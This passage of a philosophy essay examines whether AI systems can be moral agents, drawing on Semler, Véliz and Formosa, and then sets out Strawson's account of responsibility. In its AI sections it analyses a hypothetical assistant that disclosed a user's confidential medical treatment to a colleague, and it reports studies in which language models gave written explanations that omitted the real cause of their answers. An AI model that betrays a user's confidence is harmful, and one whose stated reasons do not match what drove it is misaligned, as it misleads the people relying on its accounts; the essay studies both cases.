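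Véliz also worries that if people blame algorithms, those who designed and deployed them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be slow to call software a moral agent, but it is not evidence about whether software is one. Blaming one party also does not have to excuse another. For example, a manager who orders an employee to lie is no less guilty if the employee could have refused.

### Acting for reasons without experience

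Semler, whose doctorate Véliz and the philosopher Alison Hills supervised, reaches the opposite conclusion. She asks us to imagine helping to build a robot with every capacity it can be given except consciousness. By consciousness she means phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be it. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of its mind is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning. A zombie would have only access consciousness, but Semler argues that this would be enough for each of her four capacities.

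On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if it has the right kind of causal connection to mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Many of these states do not feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but believing this does not feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the board and feel no longing for it.

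A critic could point out that the people in these examples are conscious in other ways. The philosopher John Searle held that an unconscious state counts as a mental state only if it could, in principle, become conscious. If he was right, zombies have no beliefs. But Searle's view would need its own defence, because none of the leading theories of belief that Semler considers requires experience. On those theories, a state is a belief because of what it represents, the patterns of behaviour it makes sense of, or its causes and effects.

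Moral concepts may seem to depend on experience more than ordinary beliefs do. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares the concept of moral wrongness with that of red. Suppose a blind woman has a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about red that sighted people make, but Rodogno thinks she cannot fully grasp how colours relate to moods, because that relation depends on how colours look. In the same way, someone without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means.

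Semler replies that the blind woman still has the concept of red. She can learn that blue tends to calm people, and she might guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. A being that had never felt pain could similarly know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people act. We already rely on this kind of knowledge when we think about other people's pain, which we do not feel. But Semler does not think that using a few moral words correctly is enough. A being with moral concepts should be able to combine them freely in new thoughts and distinguish moral rules from conventions, such as which side of the plate the fork goes on.

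In Semler's account, responding to moral reasons involves noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as counting for or against an action, and letting them change the decision. Suppose a man can get home faster by taking a path on which he would injure a bystander. He might notice that the bystander would get hurt without treating this as a reason to go another way. Or he might treat it as a reason but take the path anyway. If he responds to the reason, he takes the longer route, but he would have taken the shorter one if nobody had been there.

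Véliz objects that an agent must feel the pull of a reason, not only register it. Semler answers that people often make good decisions without such a feeling, or against their feelings. A tired nurse may feel like ignoring a patient's call but answer it anyway because she ought to. Feelings can also mislead. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has claimed that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they would not be afraid or frustrated. Semler agrees that feelings often help people notice what matters and act quickly, but thinks other processes could serve the same purposes.

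The disagreement extends to motivation. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that belief cannot move anyone to act morally without some passion. But many philosophers who accept that belief needs desire think of a desire as a state that works with beliefs to produce action. If they are right, a being without feelings could want other people to be well off. Semler suggests that it might have more desires like this than selfish ones, since satisfying selfish desires would give it no pleasure.

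One of Véliz's examples shows how hard it is to use zombies to settle whether responding to reasons requires feeling. A woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it responds to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. However, the zombie's brain works exactly like that of a considerate person. The zombie moves because it registers that she is in pain, it would move faster if she screamed, and it might stay where it was if she were obviously joking. People will think that something is still missing only if they already believe that feeling is part of responding to a reason.

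### Understanding why something is wrong

Semler's case is most open to doubt on moral understanding. Someone could follow a moral rulebook perfectly with no idea why its rules are good. Semler adopts Hills's test for understanding why something is so. By this test, if someone understands that telling Owen was wrong because Nadia had asked for secrecy, they can follow that explanation when another person gives it, and can also put it in their own words. They can infer from Nadia's request that telling Owen would be wrong, and when they hear that it was wrong, they can give the reason. They can also make both inferences in similar cases, such as when a friend asks them not to mention a pregnancy. Semler argues that none of these abilities requires experience.

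Some philosophers think that understanding also requires affective empathy, which means sharing other people's feelings as well as knowing what they are. Elisa Aaltola argues that psychopaths are evidence for this view, since they are good at working out what others feel but share little of it. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that they may fall short of moral agency because of other problems, such as poor rational control over their behaviour. Psychopaths are a poor test for either side, because they differ from most people in several ways at once and all have conscious experiences.

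Véliz requires only some acquaintance with pain and pleasure, which is a weaker demand than shared feelings. Semler replies that our own experience often helps us understand others less than we suppose. Someone who has been sad cannot assume that she therefore understands depression. People who have never been refugees can understand that being one matters morally, and we can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we have no idea what its suffering is like. Semler challenges her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why a slight acquaintance with pain would help anyone to understand morality as a whole.

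For some wrongs, the first part of this challenge can be answered. Torture is wrong largely because of how it feels to the victim. A being without experiences could learn that victims scream, beg and would give almost anything to make it stop. But they would do so because torture feels terrible, and the being would not know what feeling terrible is like. It would be missing the part of the explanation that makes the rest important. The octopus example does not remove this difficulty, because we can think of the octopus's pain as unpleasant in the way our own is, even if we cannot imagine it in detail. A zombie has no experiences of its own to compare it with.

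This objection does not cover every wrong. If an assistant is a moral agent, it wrongs Nadia by revealing her secret, even if she never finds out or suffers for it. Cheating in an exam can be unfair without hurting anyone. A being without experiences might therefore understand why betraying a confidence is wrong much better than why torture is wrong. Véliz would probably say that such a being could not understand betrayal either, since nothing has ever mattered to it. But she would then need to show that things can matter only to beings that feel, and Semler denies this when she says that desires need not involve feelings.

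People with serious gaps in their moral understanding are often still answerable for what they do understand. If this is also true of machines, a machine could be answerable for breaking promises without being answerable for cruelty. Capacity theorists would then have to decide how much understanding makes something a moral agent. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She says her argument is not definitive, but thinks it at least shifts the burden of proof to those who consider consciousness necessary. This is a fair assessment, because she gives good reasons to doubt that intentional action and responding to reasons require experience, but understanding the wrongness of causing suffering may still require it.

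### What language models respond to

Hills's test is easy to misapply to software, because Block's lookup table could pass it without understanding anything. A language model does more than look up answers, but it might still pass by relying on features of the wording that merely tend to accompany moral reasons.

Semler's account of responding to reasons suggests how to look for the difference. Researchers could change a morally relevant fact in a story while leaving almost all of the wording alone, or reword the story while keeping all the facts. If a model responds to reasons, its judgement should often change when the facts do but stay the same when only the wording changes.

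In 2025 the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that most of the language models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas. The models' advice could therefore flip when the researchers reworded a question so that "no" meant the opposite action. Human participants did not show this bias. The researchers thought the bias probably came from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

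Explanations can be unreliable as well. In 2023 the computer scientist Miles Turpin and his co-authors showed language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, and their written explanations did not mention the pattern. This matters for Hills's test because a model might explain a moral judgement well even though the reasons it gives did not produce the judgement.

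These experiments used models from before 2026, and newer ones may do better. Being influenced by wording also does not show that a system cannot respond to reasons. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people preferred different responses to an epidemic depending on whether the options mentioned lives saved or deaths, though the numbers were equivalent. Few would conclude that these people were not moral agents. It would count against a model if its judgements generally followed the wording and the moral facts made little difference.

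Although Semler argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, she is sceptical that existing systems, including language models, qualify as moral agents. In her thesis, submitted in January 2025, she argues that they have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. She argues that this holds both on theories that attribute beliefs from patterns of behaviour and on theories that require internal representations. She also holds that existing systems have only a minimal level of the moral competence that a moral agent needs.

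### Goals and values of one's own

Formosa and his co-authors are equally sceptical about current systems, but they put more weight on where a system's goals come from. A bacterium keeps itself alive by swimming towards nutrients and away from harmful substances, and they count this as basic agency, although the bacterium is probably not conscious. They deny that current AI systems have even this much agency, because such systems optimise for outcomes that somebody else has specified.

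It may seem odd to deny agency to a computer program but grant it to a bacterium, which did not choose its goals either, since evolution produced them. The best reason for treating the two differently is that a bacterium dies if it fails to find food, whereas nothing comparable happens to a language model that books the wrong flight. But it is unclear why an agent's own survival has to be at stake. A person who gives her life for a stranger acts against her own survival, yet she is clearly an agent.

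They also claim that language models cannot learn from events as they happen, which is only partly true of AI agents in 2026. An agent that gets an error message when it tries to open a file can try something else, and it may save notes for later. The underlying model's weights usually stay fixed while it does this, so the agent adapts within a task without being retrained.

Their argument about full autonomy does not depend on this. To be autonomous, a person must act on her own values, be able to reflect on them critically, and have a reasonable range of options. The philosopher Joseph Raz illustrated the need for options with a man trapped in a pit, who can choose only when to drink his drop of water and so hardly directs his own life. Formosa and his co-authors compare AI systems to people whose values are the result of severe oppression, because training imposes values on the systems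 that they cannot critically revise. A language model might produce the sentence "I respect myself", but on this view it has no understanding of itself that could make the sentence true.

Like language models, children do not choose their first values, but most later become able to question and change what they learned. A language model can sharply criticize its developer's rules, but doing so does not normally change how it behaves in the next conversation. A system that could revise its values in response to good arguments would be a much better candidate for autonomy, though developers might have good reasons not to build one.

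Formosa and his co-authors allow that future systems could have limited moral agency without consciousness. They compare a toaster that has a warning light because its designers wanted to prevent burns with an imaginary one that turns on its light because it has deliberated and concluded that it ought to warn people. Even the second would not be much of a moral agent, because it could only make toast and switch on a light. A better candidate would be a system that could identify moral considerations and weigh competing principles in many new situations.

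Formosa and his co-authors think the most promising design is a hybrid that learns from examples under the guidance of ethical principles. Some developers already train language models on both examples and written principles. It is harder to establish whether such a system deliberates or only appears to, and Formosa and his co-authors acknowledge that its apparent decisions might be just sophisticated pattern matching. They explore what would follow if moral agency did not require consciousness, but they do not argue that it doesn't require it. One consequence would be that a system could be a moral agent without being a moral patient, because they believe that only conscious beings can be moral patients.

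### Nadia's request as a reason

A human secretary who told Owen about Nadia's treatment might have forgotten Nadia's request or, worse, remembered it and given it too little weight. Both explanations assume that the secretary had the capacity to treat the request as a reason, but whether the assistant has that capacity is in doubt.

Engineers could investigate by running the exchange many times, with and without the request. If the assistant revealed the treatment equally often either way, the request would have made no difference to its behaviour. If it revealed the treatment less often with the request, the engineers could replace the request with something that was not an instruction, such as Nadia writing that her last employer had found out about her depression and dismissed her. A good secretary would see that this was also a reason to keep quiet. An assistant that obeyed "don't tell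 anyone" but ignored the story about the employer would look more like it was following orders than like it understood why the secret mattered.

The apology raises the same difficulty. The assistant correctly explained that Nadia's privacy mattered more than the date, but only after she had complained. To test whether it understood, the engineers could have a colleague ask it the following week why Nadia had missed lunch. Even if it answered discreetly, it might only be imitating discreet replies in its training data, so the engineers would need to try many unfamiliar cases.

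In her thesis, Semler distinguishes beings whose actions can be morally wrong from beings that can also be responsible for acting wrongly. She thinks that existing AI systems lack the capacities for either status, which rules out the position that the assistant did something wrong but nobody could properly blame it. On her account, the assistant's email was behaviour with bad effects, and any wrongdoing was human.

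Véliz would agree about the email but disagree with Semler about what could change the verdict. If a later assistant passed all these tests, Semler could accept the results as evidence that it was answerable to Nadia, provided it also had real beliefs and intentions. Véliz would still tell Nadia to take her complaint to the company, unless there was reason to think the assistant could feel.

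## Strawson's account of responsibility

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) starts with how people feel when somebody hurts, helps or ignores them. Capacity theorists usually start with what a moral agent must be able to do, and then ask whom we may blame. Strawson's essay began as a lecture to the British Academy, officially about an old dispute over free will.

### Optimists and pessimists

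The dispute is about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including what people decide. Strawson doesn't define determinism and says he does not know what the thesis is. His argument assumes only that, if determinism is true, there is some sense in which all behaviour is determined.

The people Strawson calls optimists think that blame and punishment would be legitimate even if determinism were true, because both are useful for regulating behaviour. Pessimists reply that only the guilty deserve punishment, that guilt requires responsibility, which requires freedom, and that nobody is free if determinism is true. Strawson also mentions moral sceptics, who think the idea of responsibility is confused whether or not determinism is true.

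An optimist can say that people are often free in an ordinary sense. Suppose a woman spends weeks planning a theft and carries it out for the money. Nobody forced her, she is sane, and she knew what she was doing. All this could be true even if earlier events made her decision inevitable. The optimist can add that this freedom matters because condemning people tends to improve their behaviour only when they have it.

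Strawson thinks the pessimist is right to find this answer inadequate. If the thief asked why she deserved to be in prison, it would be strange to reply that imprisoning people like her reduces theft. That may be a good reason to have prisons, but it doesn't show that she deserves to be there. The pessimist concludes that desert requires a further kind of freedom, which people could have only if determinism were false. Strawson proposes a compromise in which the optimist admits to having left out something vital and the pessimist stops looking for it in metaphysics, because it is present in ordinary human relationships.

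### Resentment and gratitude

Strawson begins with what he calls reactive attitudes, the feelings of people who are directly involved with one another, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness, love and hurt. These attitudes are responses to what philosophers now call quality of will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in their conduct. He sets punishment aside at first because people can condemn or punish somebody in a fairly detached way.

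In Strawson's best-known example, someone treads on my hand. It may hurt just as much if he did it by accident while trying to help me as if he did it out of contempt or malice, but I will generally resent the contemptuous act in a way that I do not resent the accident. The same is true of benefits. If a neighbour cuts down a tree because he knows that I want more light, I have reason to be grateful to him, but I owe him no gratitude if he only wanted the firewood, even though I get the same light.

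Sometimes the injury consists mostly or entirely of the attitude. A man who pointedly ignores a colleague's greeting does her no harm beyond the slight, but she may mind it more than a bruise. According to Strawson, someone who asks for forgiveness admits that his action showed an attitude that others could properly resent, and he disowns that attitude for the future. To forgive him is to accept this and give up the resentment.

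These reactions rest on a demand for some degree of goodwill from the people we deal with, and what we expect depends on the relationship. A woman may resent a close friend for missing her father's funeral, but she would not resent her postman for missing it. Strangers still owe each other some goodwill, and Strawson includes people who meet by chance among those who demand it.

Strawson never strictly defines "reactive attitude". The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to and hoped that his failures would prompt Strawson to do better, but Strawson replied that the lack of a strict definition didn't seem to matter. He may be right about everyday cases, but his argument about determinism depends partly on how much of our emotional life the term covers.

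### Resentment, indignation and guilt

Suppose Ben deliberately treads on Anna's hand. Anna resents it. Clare, a stranger who sees it happen, is indignant on Anna's behalf. Later, Ben feels guilty. Strawson would call Anna's attitude personal, Clare's vicarious and Ben's self-reactive. All three reflect a demand that Ben show Anna some regard, which Anna makes for herself, Clare makes for Anna, and Ben makes of himself.

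Strawson says that indignation deserves the name "moral" because people can feel it when their own interests are not at stake. But he adds that someone can also be indignant on her own account, so resentment and indignation cannot differ only in whose interests are at stake. De Mesel and Cuypers (2024) argue in *Strawson's Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes* that the two attitudes involve different kinds of demand. They draw on Strawson's essay "Social Morality and Individual Ideal" (1961), in which a moral demand belongs to a system that a community upholds. People subject to such a system must have some interest in it, because it also makes demands on others for their benefit. Most of them must also recognise some obligations under it.

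On this reading, a poet can resent his sister for not admiring his work without thinking that any rule requires her to admire it. If she reads his diary, he can be indignant as well as resentful, because he thinks that people in general should leave each other's diaries alone. This explains Strawson's remark that one can feel indignation on one's own account, which would be puzzling if resentment and indignation differed only in whose injury they were about.

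Strawson thinks that the personal, vicarious and self-reactive attitudes belong together in human life. He imagines a man who resents every slight to himself and fully accepts that he has obligations to others, but is never indignant on anyone else's behalf. This man would see himself as the only person with a general claim on other people's regard, and the only person on whom others had such a claim. Strawson calls him a kind of moral solipsist and doubts that he is even conceivable.

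### Excuses and exemptions

Anna's resentment might fade if she learned more about what happened on the platform. Perhaps Ben didn't see her hand, or somebody pushed him, or he had to step there to catch a child about to fall onto the track. Each would be an excuse. These explanations have little in common, since Ben didn't know what he was doing in the first case, had no control over it in the second, and did it knowingly for a good reason in the third. But they all show that he could have hurt Anna while having all the regard for her that she demands.

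When Ben offers an excuse, he is still the sort of person Anna can make demands on. If he says that somebody pushed him, he accepts that she was entitled to an explanation, and if she believes him, she can go on treating him as she would anyone else. Strawson therefore sees excuses as an essential part of ordinary relationships. They can also be incomplete. If Ben didn't notice Anna's hand because he was looking at his phone, he meant no harm, but she might still resent his carelessness.

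Exemptions change how we see the person, and not only what he did. Strawson divides them into two subgroups. The first covers people who are normally fit targets of reactive attitudes but acted in abnormal circumstances. Ben may have been under terrible strain, or a hypnotist may have planted a suggestion that made him step on the hand. In such cases people say that he "wasn't himself". Strawson finds the phrase logically comic but takes it seriously, since we are less inclined to resent Ben as he normally is for what he did when he was not himself.

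The second subgroup, which Strawson considers far more important, covers people who are psychologically abnormal or morally undeveloped even when their circumstances are normal. His examples include young children, people with severe mental illness and people whose behaviour is compulsive. Suppose Ben trod on Anna's hand deliberately because he had a delusion that it was a snake. He would lack the usual excuse that it was an accident, but Anna would probably stop wanting an apology and start wondering whether anyone was looking after him. According to Strawson, we tend to suspend the whole range of reactive attitudes towards such people. To the extent that we do, we do not see them as morally responsible agents or as members of the moral community.

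### The participant and objective attitudes

The change in Anna illustrates Strawson's contrast between two ways of regarding people. When she resents Ben and wants an explanation, she takes the participant attitude towards him, treating him as a party to a human relationship. She takes the objective attitude when she sees him as someone who needs care or control, a person to manage, treat, train or perhaps just avoid.

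The objective attitude can include fear, revulsion, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness or the love that two adults feel for each other. Strawson says that if your attitude towards someone is wholly objective, you can fight him, talk to him and even negotiate with him, but you cannot quarrel with him and can only pretend to reason with him.

People sometimes take the objective attitude towards normal adults too. Strawson mentions doing so as an aid to policy, out of intellectual curiosity, or as a refuge from "the strains of involvement". For example, a woman whose brother insults her at every family dinner may get through the evening by observing him as if he were a patient. She notes that he has had three glasses of wine and that he is always like this when their mother praises her. His remarks hurt less while she thinks of him this way. But Strawson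 doubts that anyone can keep this up for long with a normal person. If the insults continue, she may have to do something else, such as stop seeing him.

If a woman takes the objective attitude toward her brother because she needs a rest from being angry with him, he is no less responsible. Taking this attitude toward someone therefore doesn't show that they are exempt, since people also take it for reasons of their own. The objective and participant attitudes can also coexist to some extent. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient, but one aim of the treatment is to make this suspension unnecessary.

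### Children

Young children fall between the two sides of the contrast. Strawson says that they are potentially, and increasingly, capable of having the full range of moral attitudes and of being proper objects of them, but are not yet truly capable of either. Parents therefore have to compromise between the objective and participant attitudes, and the compromise keeps shifting toward full participation.

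A father whose three-year-old bites her brother may tell her it was unkind and she should say sorry. He is partly training her, since he doesn't think she has wronged her brother as an adult would have. But he is also addressing her as someone who can begin to understand what she did. At ten she may apologise because she regrets hurting him. In Strawson's words, "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". The rehearsals need not end on a particular day, so an account of responsibility that allowed only full members of the moral community and complete outsiders would misdescribe childhood.

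### Would determinism excuse or exempt everyone?

Strawson asks whether accepting determinism would or should lead us to give up the reactive attitudes. He begins with excuses. Determinism doesn't imply that everyone who hurts someone does so by accident, in ignorance or for a sufficiently good reason. If all injuries were like that, it would be because everyone had goodwill, which determinism gives us no reason to expect.

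John Martin Fischer objects that Strawson's list of excuses includes "He couldn't help it" and "They left him no alternative". If determinism means that nobody could ever have acted differently, these excuses might apply to everyone. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, discusses this objection and a reply that Strawson could give. When people say that someone couldn't help it, they usually mean that a specific obstacle stood in the way, such as a locked door or a lack of money. A rich man who refuses to help a starving neighbour cannot excuse himself by saying that it wasn't in his nature to be generous, and saying so would make him look worse. This is a good account of what the excuse normally means, though pessimists will say that our normal excuses leave out a deeper obstacle.

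Strawson then argues that determinism could not show that everyone is exempt from responsibility, because not everyone can be abnormal. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, objects that this confuses being abnormal with being incapable. Everyone could have eyesight too bad for driving, even though not everyone can have unusually bad eyesight. In the same way, everyone might lack some ability that responsibility requires, and nobody would be abnormal for lacking it.

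One possible reply is that our demands depend on what people can ordinarily manage. If everyone's eyesight got worse, we would make road signs bigger and expect drivers to read those. Likewise, if people had always been more forgetful, friends would probably expect each other to remember less, and someone who forgot a birthday would not need an exemption. This fits a point in Hieronymi (2020), *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, that Strawson accuses his opponents of a kind of contradiction as well as making a claim about human psychology. But demands can adjust only so far, because people who could not understand demands at all could not have relationships of this kind, however low the standard.

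Strawson also has a better argument, which doesn't rely on the word "abnormal". We exempt people because they suffer from delusions, don't act for conscious purposes or lack a moral sense, and determinism gives us no reason to think that any of these incapacities is universal.

The philosopher Rajendra Prasad found a gap in this argument as well. Even if determinism doesn't imply any of the familiar excuses or exemptions, it might make resentment inappropriate by itself. Similarly, heavy rain can make a football pitch unplayable, and frost doesn't imply heavy rain, but frost can still make the pitch unplayable by itself. Strawson could add that only the familiar considerations can make resentment inappropriate, but this assumes what he needs to prove. De Mesel reports that Strawson later accepted the criticism and argued directly that people can act freely even if determinism is true.

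### Why we exempt people

Strawson also argues that when we do take the objective attitude towards someone, our reason is never that their behaviour was determined in a sense that might apply to all behaviour. We exempt a deluded man because he has lost touch with reality, and we would do so whatever we thought about determinism.

Children also support the view that we don't exempt people from responsibility because their behaviour is determined. A child becomes responsible gradually and unevenly, but it would be absurd to say that her behaviour gradually stops being determined. Psychoanalysis suggests the same. If all behaviour is determined, and we exempted neurotic patients for that reason, successful treatment could never give us a reason to stop exempting them. Strawson thinks the relevant change is that conscious purposes now explain behaviour that only unconscious ones explained before.

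However, Strawson's own examples include people who were "peculiarly unfortunate" in their upbringing, and Gary Watson has argued that determinism may matter in such cases. As Russell explains, Watson discusses a real murderer whose cruel crime provokes intense anger, but whose brutal childhood also provokes pity. If determinism is true, it seems that anybody with the same nature and experiences would have become just as bad. The rest of us were luckier, and thinking about this tends to make us less sure of our anger.

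A defender of Strawson can say that a terrible childhood exempts someone only if it leaves him unable to take part in ordinary relationships, and that many people with terrible childhoods are able to. This explains why a bad upbringing doesn't always exempt someone, but not why learning about someone's childhood can soften our anger even when we think he has all the usual abilities. Watson thinks such cases should leave us ambivalent, though he doesn't conclude that nobody is responsible. If he is right, thinking about determinism can rightly affect some of our reactive attitudes without ending them all.

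### Could we stop resenting one another?

Strawson considers whether accepting determinism could lead people to take the objective attitude towards everyone, all the time. He admits this is not self-contradictory, but calls it "practically inconceivable" for human beings as we are. He thinks our commitment to ordinary relationships is too deep for a theory to dislodge, and that being in such relationships involves being open to reactive attitudes. On his view, a permanently objective attitude would leave each of us isolated.

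Russell replies that being prone to resentment is different from resenting anyone in particular. If we discovered that somebody had been secretly controlling everyone's behaviour, we would still be prone to resentment, but we might conclude that every instance of it had been a mistake. Even if we could not stop feeling it, this would not show that it was justified. Someone with a phobia may be unable to stop fearing spiders she knows are harmless.

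This is a serious objection to relying on human psychology alone. Strawson's best response is that secret control is a much more specific discovery than determinism. We would learn from it that a person's conduct expressed someone else's will, and we could not infer whose will it expressed from determinism alone. This response depends on his earlier arguments about excuses and exemptions, and Prasad's criticism shows that those arguments need support from an account of what freedom is.

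Other critics, including Derk Pereboom and Tamler Sommers, doubt that life without resentment would be so bleak. Parents can love a child who treats them badly without resenting it, and friends might respond to a betrayal with sadness instead of anger. Strawson could answer that he is talking about the whole range of reactive attitudes, including gratitude, hurt feelings and mutual adult love. If a woman's husband lied to her and she felt only the kind of sadness she would feel about bad weather, it would be hard to see what his honesty had meant to her. But this reply works better for hurt feelings than for the desire to see him suffer, and people might be able to give up some reactive attitudes while keeping others. Because Strawson chose not to define the category, it is hard to say how much this would weaken his argument.

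### Would it be rational to stop?

A critic might complain that Strawson has described only what people would do, not what it would be rational to do. Strawson gives two answers. The first is that our commitment to ordinary relationships is part of the framework of human life, and we can't review it as we review particular cases. We can ask whether Anna was right to resent Ben, or whether people in general are too quick to take offence. But he thinks the framework as a whole neither needs nor allows a justification from outside. He compares it to induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about new cases from past ones. People can improve how they do this, but they never chose to start and could not choose to stop.

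The comparison with induction is less reassuring than Strawson suggests. Nobody could get through a day without expecting the future to resemble the past in some ways, but people regularly decide that a particular grudge is unfair and try to let go of it. A critic of resentment could ask us to do this more and more often without asking us to give up our ordinary ways of relating to people all at once.

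Strawson also answers that if we did have a choice, it would be rational to base it on how each option would enrich or impoverish human life, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant. He adds that even if a more objective attitude would make us more purely rational, it might not be rational to choose to adopt it. He points out that pessimists have never explained how the falsity of determinism would make it rational to keep the reactive attitudes.

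This seems to bring back the optimist's mistake. If blame is unfair to the thief, the fact that life would be poorer without it is not enough to justify it. McGeer (2014) accepts that Strawson's defence of responsibility is partly consequentialist, because it appeals to the good effects of our practices, and thinks this supports his appeal to human nature. Alternatively, a defender can stress that Strawson discusses gains and losses only when writing about an imaginary choice. On that reading, we decide whether the thief deserves blame within our practices, by asking what she did, what attitude it showed, and whether she has an excuse or an exemption.

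### What the optimist left out

Strawson thinks the optimist's account leaves out the attitudes that condemnation and punishment express. These practices may well discourage theft, but they also express indignation, which is a response to someone who has disregarded a moral demand. He even claims that making the demand consists in being prone to such attitudes. People who didn't mind at all how others treated them could announce rules, but they would not be making moral demands in his sense.

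Those who are indignant at the thief withdraw some of their goodwill from her and may be prepared to see her suffer for what she did. But they still regard her as a member of the moral community who has violated its demands. She may see herself this way too, and accept her punishment as deserved. If the authorities saw her only as a source of future thefts, they might treat her more gently, but they would be managing her. This is why the optimist's account shocks the pessimist, who feels that it offends the humanity of the offender.

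Strawson doesn't think this makes every punishment acceptable. If a penalty doesn't have the good effects people expected, they may have reason to change or abandon it. He also accepts that resentment and indignation take different forms in different cultures, and that people who feel them are prone to self-deception and hidden cruelty. But he claims that without any such attitudes, we would hardly have anything recognisable as human society.

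### Relationships and the abilities they need

The account is relational in more than one way. Reactive attitudes respond to how one person regards another, and how much regard is enough depends on their relationship. More fundamentally, Strawson explains responsible agency in terms of a person's place in relationships where people make demands of each other. Exemptions remove someone from that place, at least for a time, while excuses do not.

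A responsible agent need not currently have friends, or anyone to talk to. Strawson exempts people because something incapacitates them for ordinary relationships, and thirty years alone after a shipwreck need not do that. If a sailor landed and the castaway stole his boat, the sailor could resent her at once.

But Strawson says little about what this capacity involves. Russell collects Strawson's scattered remarks and finds that a responsible agent apparently needs a sense of reality, conduct that makes sense in terms of conscious purposes, an ability to be reasoned with, and a moral sense, including a susceptibility to attitudes such as guilt. Strawson mentions these mostly by describing people who lack them, and he doesn't say whether the list is complete or how much of each ability is enough. Readers also disagree about whether such abilities explain why our attitudes are fitting or the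 attitudes are more basic. His later writings are relevant to this dispute.

The omission matters most in difficult cases. Strawson says that we tend to exempt someone who wholly lacks a moral sense. But someone who has a conscience and ignores it is an obvious target for indignation. Many people who do terrible things fall in between. A man might feel guilty when he lets down his family but feel nothing when he cheats strangers. His victims could see this as contempt, which would be a reason to resent him, or as a gap in his moral sense, which might partly exempt him. To decide, they would need to know what he can feel and understand, and how much of that ability a responsible person must have.

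## What makes someone a fit target of resentment

When Ben deliberately treads on Anna's hand, her resentment is proper and he is responsible for what he did. Strawson's readers disagree about which of these facts explains the other. Some think Anna's resentment is proper because Ben is responsible, so in resenting him she recognises something already true of him. Others think Ben is responsible because resentment towards him is proper, which would mean that relationships help to make people moral agents.

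### Two orders of explanation

A death cap mushroom is poisonous whether or not anyone fears it, and people are right to fear eating it because it is poisonous. Jokes seem different, since it is hard to say what makes a joke funny without mentioning that it amuses people. Many readers think Strawson saw being responsible as more like being funny than like being poisonous. Philosophers call this idea the reversal because it reverses the usual assumption that we hold people responsible because they are responsible.

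In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace proposed that someone is morally responsible if and only if it would be appropriate to hold them responsible. Both sides can accept this, because it leaves open whether being responsible explains why it is appropriate to hold someone responsible, or the other way round. De Mesel summarises David Shoemaker as taking the second view, that people are responsible because a reactive attitude towards them would be fitting.

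The obvious objection to the reversal is that it gives communities too much power. In 1386, a court in the Norman town of Falaise sentenced a sow to hang for killing a child. If treating something as responsible made it responsible, the townspeople's anger could have made the sow a murderer. Likewise, if nobody in a town minded when masters beat their servants, the masters would not be responsible for the beatings. Heyndels, in *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*, notes that many authors have criticised the reversal for leaving no room for communities to be mistaken about who is responsible.

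A defender can reply that responsibility depends on when resentment is proper, not on when people feel it. Resenting the sow was improper because it could not understand that killing a child was wrong. But then the sow's lack of understanding seems to explain why it was not responsible, and it is unclear what resentment adds to that explanation.

The philosopher Patrick Todd raised a similar problem in 2016. If our practice of blaming explains who is blameworthy, it seems that small children would be blameworthy if we blamed them. Defenders of the reversal must either accept this or show how the practice can explain blameworthiness without implying it. Todd also argued that the plausible versions of the reversal do not threaten libertarians, who think that responsibility requires choices that nothing determined in advance. Libertarians can agree that people are responsible when resentment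 is appropriate, and add that it is appropriate only towards people who make such choices.

The comparison with jokes suggests a way to avoid Todd's conclusion about children. Perhaps a joke is funny if it amuses people with the sense of humour we actually have. By that standard, funerals would not become funny if a disease made everyone laugh at them. Similarly, perhaps toddlers are not blameworthy, because people with our actual emotional dispositions would not resent them if they knew what toddlers were like. However, the people of Falaise could have appealed to their own dispositions in the same way, and this reply gives them no reason to prefer ours.

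Heyndels and De Mesel defend a more modest version. They argue that our practices settle the criteria for being responsible, but not who meets them. The rules of football settle what counts as a goal, but a referee can still wrongly disallow one. Anna can be wrong about Ben in the same way. They add that natural facts about human beings also help to settle the criteria, so a community could not change them just by deciding to. This view allows for mistakes about particular people, but it is less clear whether a whole community could have the wrong criteria, as most of us would say of a town that put pigs on trial.

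Maria Alvarez denies that Strawson accepted the reversal. The remark that most suggests he did is that we can recover all that we mean by words such as "responsibility" and "desert" only by attending to the reactive attitudes. But this remark is about how to understand those words, and it need not imply that the attitudes make anyone responsible. Strawson's examples also support Alvarez. When we stop resenting a man because he is deluded, a fact about him explains the change.

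### Strawson's later answer

Strawson was more explicit in the 1990s, after he accepted Rajendra Prasad's criticism of his argument about determinism. In his reply to Prasad, he agreed that we rightly judge an action morally only if the agent could have acted otherwise. De Mesel finds these conditions of responsibility in the reply:

- No overwhelming force or inner compulsion made the agent act.
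- The agent had the material and mental resources to do something else.
- The agent had an opportunity to do something else.
- The agent knew what he was doing.
- The agent was aware of other possibilities.
- The agent chose in the light of his beliefs, preferences and attitudes, including moral ones.

De Mesel suggests that the conditions about compulsion, resources and opportunity are what Strawson means by the ability to do otherwise. Strawson saw no conflict between the list and determinism. He also said he was content if he had "dwindled into a mere compatibilist", someone who thinks people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true.

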